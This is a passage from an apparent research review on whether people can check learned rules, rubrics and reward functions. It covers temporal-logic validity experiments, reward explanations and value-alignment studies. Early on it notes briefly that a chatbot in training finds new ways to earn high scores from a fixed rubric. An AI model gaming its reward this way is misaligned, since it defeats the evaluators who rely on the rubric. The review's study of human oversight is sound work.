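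Other recent projects write a rubric, a set of grading criteria, for each question instead of one list for a whole dataset. *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a model contrast preferred and rejected replies to produce both strict requirements and broader principles. It then keeps only the rubrics that lead a judge to the original label. This removes misleading criteria, but the remaining rubrics have only been shown to work with that judge.

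A fixed rubric can also become outdated, because a chatbot in training finds new ways to earn a high score. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore adds criteria during training by comparing the chatbot's latest replies. The added criteria improved results on three benchmarks by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone. Because the rubric changes, someone who approved it at the start would have to read it again later.

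For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 people compared research reports on four dimensions. The team gave them no fixed weights, so that their choices would show how people trade the dimensions off. Each person also wrote a short reason for every choice, but the team used these reasons only for quality control.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) makes the weighing more explicit. A language model compares two replies on each criterion separately, and a mathematical function combines the results into a margin that should be positive when the first reply is the preferred one. In principle, a reader can then see how much each criterion contributed to a verdict, which isn't visible when a judge uses a flat list. The interpretation of each criterion, and the comparison of the replies against it, still depend on the language model.

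## Experiments on whether people can check a learned rule

To measure how often people misjudge rules they can read, experimenters need rules whose faults they already know. The most direct experiments of this kind come from robotics rather than from research on moral judgement, and they use simple games in which there is no dispute about whether a rule is good enough.

### Rules for capturing a flag

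Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about what a machine must do over time. Two of its operators mean "always, between these times" and "at some point between these times". For example, the rule "always, from step 0 to step 30, y is greater than 2" requires a robot to stay out of the bottom rows of a grid during those steps. Programs can learn such rules from recorded behaviour, and researchers often call them interpretable because every symbol has an exact meaning that someone can put into English.

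Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this claim on 62 adults. Most came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and some came from research groups that work with formal logic. Each participant saw 30 pairs of a map and a rule. A blue robot had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never moved. The participant had to decide whether the rule guaranteed a win and could give three answers:

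- the rule is valid, because every path that obeys it wins;
- the rule is invalid, because no path can obey it;
- the rule is invalid, because some path that obeys it loses.

Suppose a rule requires the robot to be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps and back home at some point in the next 10. The rule is invalid because it allows a detour past a red player. Someone who pictures only the safe, winning route that a sensible robot would take will approve the rule.

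On average, participants answered 13.6 of the 30 questions correctly, or 45%. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33%, but always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half of the rules were valid. The scoring was fairly strict, since participants who rightly rejected a rule for the wrong reason apparently got no credit. Even so, the rules were short and concerned a small grid, and participants earned more money for each correct answer.

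Siu and colleagues showed people the rules as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. People preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main difficulty. An earlier study they cite supports this. Students on a formal specification course recognised the symbols of another notation 89% of the time, but correctly interpreted logical implications only 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time.

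Participants who knew more formal logic did slightly better (rank correlation 0.28). The 13 participants most familiar with it were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Among all participants, confidence was less than a tenth of a standard deviation higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, so asking evaluators how sure they are would hardly help to find their mistakes.

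Siu and colleagues also looked for earlier evidence that people can use such rules. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called rules in temporal logic interpretable or something similar. Three cited relevant social science, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

### The tendency to approve

Participants judged valid rules correctly much more often than not, but they were wrong much more often than right about rules that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning path, although the question was about all paths.

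An evaluator who approves most rules, whether sound or faulty, can have a respectable record even though their checking achieves almost nothing. Suppose they approve 70% of sound rules and 60% of faulty ones, and 90 of the 100 rules they check are sound. They will approve 63 sound rules and 6 faulty ones, so 91% of the approved rules are sound, compared with 90% before anyone checked them.

To see whether the bias occurs elsewhere, the team reanalysed data from a study by Greenman and colleagues, in which students and researchers trained in a related logic judged whether a given sequence of events obeyed a rule. This task is easier, with two possible answers instead of three, and people did better at it, but they again had more trouble when the correct answer was no. In one round, they were not right significantly more often than wrong about sequences that broke the rule.

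### Asking people to draw the paths

If people approve a bad rule because they imagine only one path, making them produce more paths might help. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same short title, tested this on 55 people. Each judged ten rules in a similar game, this time with only "valid" and "invalid" as possible answers.

Two groups had to draw paths before they answered, and a control group drew nothing. To call a rule valid, the drawing groups had to draw three paths that obeyed it and won. To call it invalid, they had to draw one path that obeyed it and lost, which proves the rule invalid if the path is correct. For one of the drawing groups, software rejected any path that broke the rule.

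| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The groups did not differ significantly, although drawing paths nearly doubled the time. After the team excluded eight people who had given up, each group had only about 13 to 15 members. The experiment rules out a dramatic improvement, but it could easily have missed a real gain of ten percentage points, which would still be useful. The rise from 45% to 65% between the two experiments does not show that people had become better at checking, because the second had two possible answers instead of three, and different rules and instructions.

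The paths people drew help explain their mistakes. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to obey. Among people checking an invalid rule, those who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than those who correctly rejected it. The people who approved it had understood the rule well enough to follow it, but three winning paths can't show that no losing path exists. Some of those who rejected it gave the right answer for a bad reason, because the losing path they drew broke the rule.

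One participant had a better strategy, which was to look for the worst path the rule allowed instead of a typical one: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for such cases in their work, like lawyers and compliance officers, and having software generate unusual paths for evaluators to inspect.

In this experiment, whether a rule was valid did not significantly affect accuracy, so the tendency to approve may depend on the task. The two groups that drew paths had to make three drawings to approve a rule but only one to reject it, which could have discouraged easy approvals, though that wouldn't explain the control group's results.

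### Reading a reward function

A reward function presents a different problem from a rule about paths because it ranks behaviour instead of permitting or forbidding it. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) lists the ways to explain one. Designers can show people all the features and their weights, only the most important ones, or broader concepts that each combine several features. They can also show behaviour: the best and worst courses of action, what the machine does in critical situations, or how much each part of the reward contributes to a choice.

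They also proposed four tests of understanding, in which people describe how the machine decides, identify the features it uses and weight them, predict which of several courses of action it prefers, or demonstrate the behaviour that would earn the most reward. Someone may pass one test and fail another, for example by knowing every weight but being unable to work out which behaviour would earn the most reward.

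*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that as the number of features grew, people understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload. Showing them the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but people also reported a higher workload when the information was complete or nearly complete. Explaining the reward through broader concepts was the next most effective approach. In complex settings, people reported a lower workload with this approach and rated it more favourably.

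These results suggest that people can learn a lot from a short list of weights. They are less encouraging for longer lists, such as the 211 weights of the Moral Machine rule. The designer would probably need to condense a list that long for readers and decide how much detail to leave out.

### How much detail to leave out

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) studied this decision with maps of rewards. In one experiment, people had to find the most rewarding route through a 5-by-5 grid in which each square had a value between −1 and 1. They saw a simplified map that divided the squares into one to eight groups.

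Two numbers describe such a map. Complexity is how much information the map keeps about which square is which, in bits. Sorting items into two equal groups keeps 1 bit, and sorting them into eight equal groups keeps 3. Distortion is the average squared error someone makes when using the map to estimate each square's value. Merging squares worth 0.9 and 0.7 and showing both as 0.8 gives a squared error of 0.01 for each. Merging squares worth 0.9 and −0.9 and showing both as 0 gives an error of 0.81 for each. Both maps are equally simple, but the second is much more misleading. The information bottleneck method searches for groupings that keep as much information about the reward as possible for a given complexity.

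The team measured understanding in two ways. In the ranking test, people put features, such as squares of the grid, in order of value. The score is the number of pairwise comparisons that the person's ranking shares with the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. If the true order is A, B, C and someone answers A, C, B, the two rankings share "A above B" and "A above C". They differ on B and C, which adds two more comparisons to the total, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. In the route test, people drew the best route they could find, and the score was

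1 − (reward of best route − reward of person's route) / (reward of best route − reward of worst route)

If the best route earns 3, the worst earns −2 and the person's route earns 2, the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

Fifty-one people took part in the grid experiment. Another 47 took part in a version where rewards depended on the colour of samples. The table gives rank correlations:

| Rewards | Ranking score and distortion | Route score and distortion | Workload and complexity |
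|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random values | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, values falling with distance from one square | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smooth changes | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, abrupt changes | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

Rankings were clearly worse when the maps were more distorted. This is partly built into the test, because nobody can tell which of two merged squares is worth more. The link between complexity and workload was weaker, though it became significant when the team combined the two grids and allowed for differences between people. In the colour task, less distorted maps did not reliably lead to better routes. Sanneman and colleagues think the colour maps were harder to read, which would mean an explanation can contain the right information and still not help.

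In all these experiments, people learned a reward function that somebody else had chosen, and a good score meant that they had understood it. People who evaluate a learned norm must also compare it with what they wanted. Someone could get a perfect score on both tests without asking whether the reward function was a good one.

### A fault that eight people mentioned

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019; a different team from the one behind MedEthEx) reports an experiment that gives some idea of how often people notice a fault without being told to look for one. In it, 124 people with no training in AI watched a program play a simple strategy game in which it had to choose which of four objects to attack. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the program's choice and then saw what it did.

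One group saw only the game. Another also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affected the program's predictions. A third saw the game with reward bars, and a fourth saw it with both maps and bars. The reward bars divided the program's prediction of its future score into six parts, such as points for destroying enemy forts and penalties for damaging friendly ones. The parts added up exactly to the total that the program used to choose, so the bars were not the kind of approximation Rudin criticises.

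At the end, everyone described how the program made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group given both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group given neither. How well people predicted the next move varied a lot between decisions, and no group clearly improved during the session.

The program also had a real fault. It often predicted heavy penalties for damage to friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy. In an invented example, the bars for attacking an enemy fort might show +120 for enemy losses and −50 for friendly losses. The fault came from training, when the program sometimes made random moves and learned to expect the damage they caused. It kept expecting that damage after it stopped making random moves. Watching it play would not have revealed the problem, because its choices still looked sensible and it appeared never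 to attack a friendly object unless it had no alternative.

Only eight people mentioned this fault, and all eight had seen the reward bars. If the four groups were about the same size, that is roughly one in eight of the people who saw the bars. Anderson and colleagues had not asked anyone to look for faults, and more people might have found this one if asked. Still, the result shows that a readable reward can reveal an error that is not apparent from behaviour, although most readers may overlook it.

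### Few experiments with planted errors

Researchers could test this more directly by planting an error in a learned norm, such as rewarding a robot hand for covering an object instead of holding it, and asking evaluators to find the error. Such experiments were still rare in 2025 and 2026, though some recent studies measure related abilities.

In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 15 people scored a language model's replies against written descriptions of objectives that a program had inferred from the model's training. Each description came with a scoring guide and examples. The participants made 400 judgements in all, and a language model scored replies in a similar way. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.497, so each accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The participants and the scoring model evidently judged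 rather differently from the same descriptions, although careless answers from the participants could explain some of the gap. These results don't show whether the participants would have noticed a bad objective.

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), people who work with reinforcement learning chose between reward functions. In some conditions they also saw a score for how well each function's ranking of behaviour agreed with a person's. Sixty-four percent of participants least liked the condition that showed only the reward functions. Some valued seeing both the overall score and which examples a function ranked correctly. If specialists would rather not judge a reward function by reading it, ordinary evaluators will probably need examples too.

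Most other evidence about readability is opinion, such as the three researchers' ratings of whether the names of features in preference data were clear. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) calls the interpretability of reward models an open challenge. It says researchers still need to find out whether the reasons some reward models write for their scores are consistent and faithful.

Siu and colleagues' invalid rules are the closest thing to planted errors, although people wrote them for the experiment and no program learned them. The team recommends showing people several rules and asking which one is sound, instead of asking whether a single rule is. This would also suit tests of learned norms, because a person who has to choose can't simply approve everything.

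### Explanations that the evaluator can correct

REVEALE, a method by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, uses a similar choice to correct a reward function. Their example is a self-driving car that has learned from recordings in which drivers stop for a person crossing the road with dogs. The recordings never show a dog alone. They therefore fit a reward for stopping for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object at all, including a plastic bag. The intended rule is to stop for people or dogs. REVEALE works in a loop:

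1. The program finds the reward function that best fits the recordings.
2. A tester picks a situation from the recordings, and the program states its reward there and how much each feature contributed.
3. If the explanation looks wrong, the program offers another from a different reward function that also fits, and the tester picks the better one.
4. The program rules out reward functions that conflict with the tester's answers, and starts again.

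If the car has learned to stop for people with dogs only because of the people, its explanation may give "dog" very little weight. The tester can object to this without having thought of a dog crossing alone. This helps when different rewards fit the same data, because the tester judges the car's reasons as well as its behaviour. In the team's simulations, more recordings from the same source eventually stopped improving the learned reward, while feedback on explanations improved it further.

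When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a tester who could state exactly how much each feature should contribute would be giving the program all the weights, so one answer would be enough. Choosing between two explanations gives less information. If the pairs are random, each answer rules out half of the remaining reward functions on average, so seven answers would rule out about 99%.

The type of explanation also affects what the program learns. A saliency map shows how strongly a feature affects the reward but not in which direction. With five features, up to 32 combinations of positive and negative weights would produce the same map. In the simulated road with dogs, feedback on saliency maps taught the program that dogs were important, but not whether to stop for them or head towards them. It averaged −15.6, compared with −4.2 with no feedback on explanations and −2.0 for the true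 reward. With explanations that included the direction, it came within 0.01 of the best possible result.

Mahmud and colleagues ran these tests in five simulated settings and report no human testers. Their mathematical results also assume that every answer is correct. The experiments with temporal logic give reason to doubt that assumption, though choosing the better of two short explanations may be much easier than judging every path a rule allows.

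Counterfactual trajectories explain a reward by comparing a course of action with an altered version and showing how the reward changes. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions With Counterfactual Trajectories* reports that these explanations helped a "proxy-human model", a program trained on them, predict rewards for new behaviour. This shows that the explanations contain useful information, but not that a person could extract it.

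### Questions that show what a robot has learned

Evaluators can also learn about a program from the questions it gives them. MORAL, for example, picks the pair of runs whose comparison will reveal the most about the evaluator's weights. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) points out that such questions can be hard for the person answering them to interpret.

Suppose a robot carrying coffee has learned to keep away from a laptop but doesn't know how fast to move. It could ask the person to choose between a fast route and a slow one that both avoid the laptop, and the person could infer that it has already learned about the laptop. A question that narrows down the remaining possibilities more efficiently might include a route straight over the laptop, but then the person would reasonably worry that the robot had learned nothing.

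Robots can choose questions to learn people's preferences or to show people what they have learned so far. In simulations and studies with people, robots that pursued only one of these aims did no better on the other than robots that asked questions at random. Robots that balanced both aims learned efficiently, and people could follow what the robots were learning. This approach requires no formula or written summary, but people have to infer the learned norm from a handful of examples, and they may infer more than the robot has learned.

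### Two-way value alignment

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) measured both how well robots learned a person's values and how well the person understood what the robots had learned. The 135 participants each commanded three simulated robots that had to find a safe route across an unknown map. On the way, the robots could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more of the map or collect resources. Each participant received percentages that set the importance of these four goals, and the robots had to infer those percentages.

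In each round, every robot proposed a route, and the participant accepted or rejected it. The program treated accepted routes as a better fit to the participant's values than rejected ones. It also treated the answers as an attempt to teach it, so its estimate of those values took into account why the participant had given this combination of answers rather than another. One group saw only the proposals. Another also saw a short reason, such as that a route was among the best for saving time. A third saw a fuller explanation, including what the robot would give up and how its estimate of the values was changing.

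The rank correlation between the order of importance the robots inferred for the goals and the true order was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with short ones and 0.5 with full ones. Leaving ties aside, this means the robots put about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals in the right order. The program learned in the same way in all three groups, so the explanations must have helped people give more useful answers. The difference between short and full explanations was not significant.

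Full explanations did help people understand the robots. From halfway through the game, participants who saw full explanations were better than both other groups at estimating which goals the robots prioritized. People who saw only the proposals did not improve at this during the game, even though they repeatedly corrected the robots.

Better understanding of the robots did not lead to significantly better teaching. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have been too busy with the rest of the game to use the extra detail. Or the detail may have been of little use, since three yes-or-no answers allow only eight possible responses per round. The groups also did not differ in how much they trusted the robots, so a developer who measured only trust would have missed the benefit of explanations.

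This study is some of the best evidence that readable norms help people correct a machine, because real people gave the feedback and the team could check the result. But the participants worked from percentages on a screen rather than their own values. People using their own values may be less sure what they want, as the kidney interviews showed, and nobody could then calculate how close the robots had come to it.

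### Letting people choose the model that votes for them

Some researchers have let people check models of their own views before putting the models to use. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food. Its staff chose which organisation received each donation, weighing fairness against how far volunteers had to drive. The researchers wanted an algorithm that reflected the views of donors, volunteers, recipients and staff.

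Participants built models of how they thought donations should be distributed. They could compare a model learned from their own choices with rules they had written, and decide which should represent them. For each donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings. With three possible recipients, a model's first-ranked recipient gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0, and the recipient with the highest total comes first. Staff saw the recommendations with an explanation and made the final decision.

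Comparing the two models let people see a difference between their choices and their stated values, but it doesn't settle which model is more accurate. Someone may prefer the learned model because it captures trade-offs they couldn't put into words, or prefer the written rules because their choices included habits they regret. Lee and colleagues also found that the way people built their models may have influenced the beliefs they expressed.

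Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the temporal logic experiments, but it may be a better one here, because people know their own views on food donations better than they know every path through a grid. In a test on past donations, the combined algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, and no less efficiently. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation's managers made decisions. A method that copied those decisions would have learned the inconsistencies as part of the norm.
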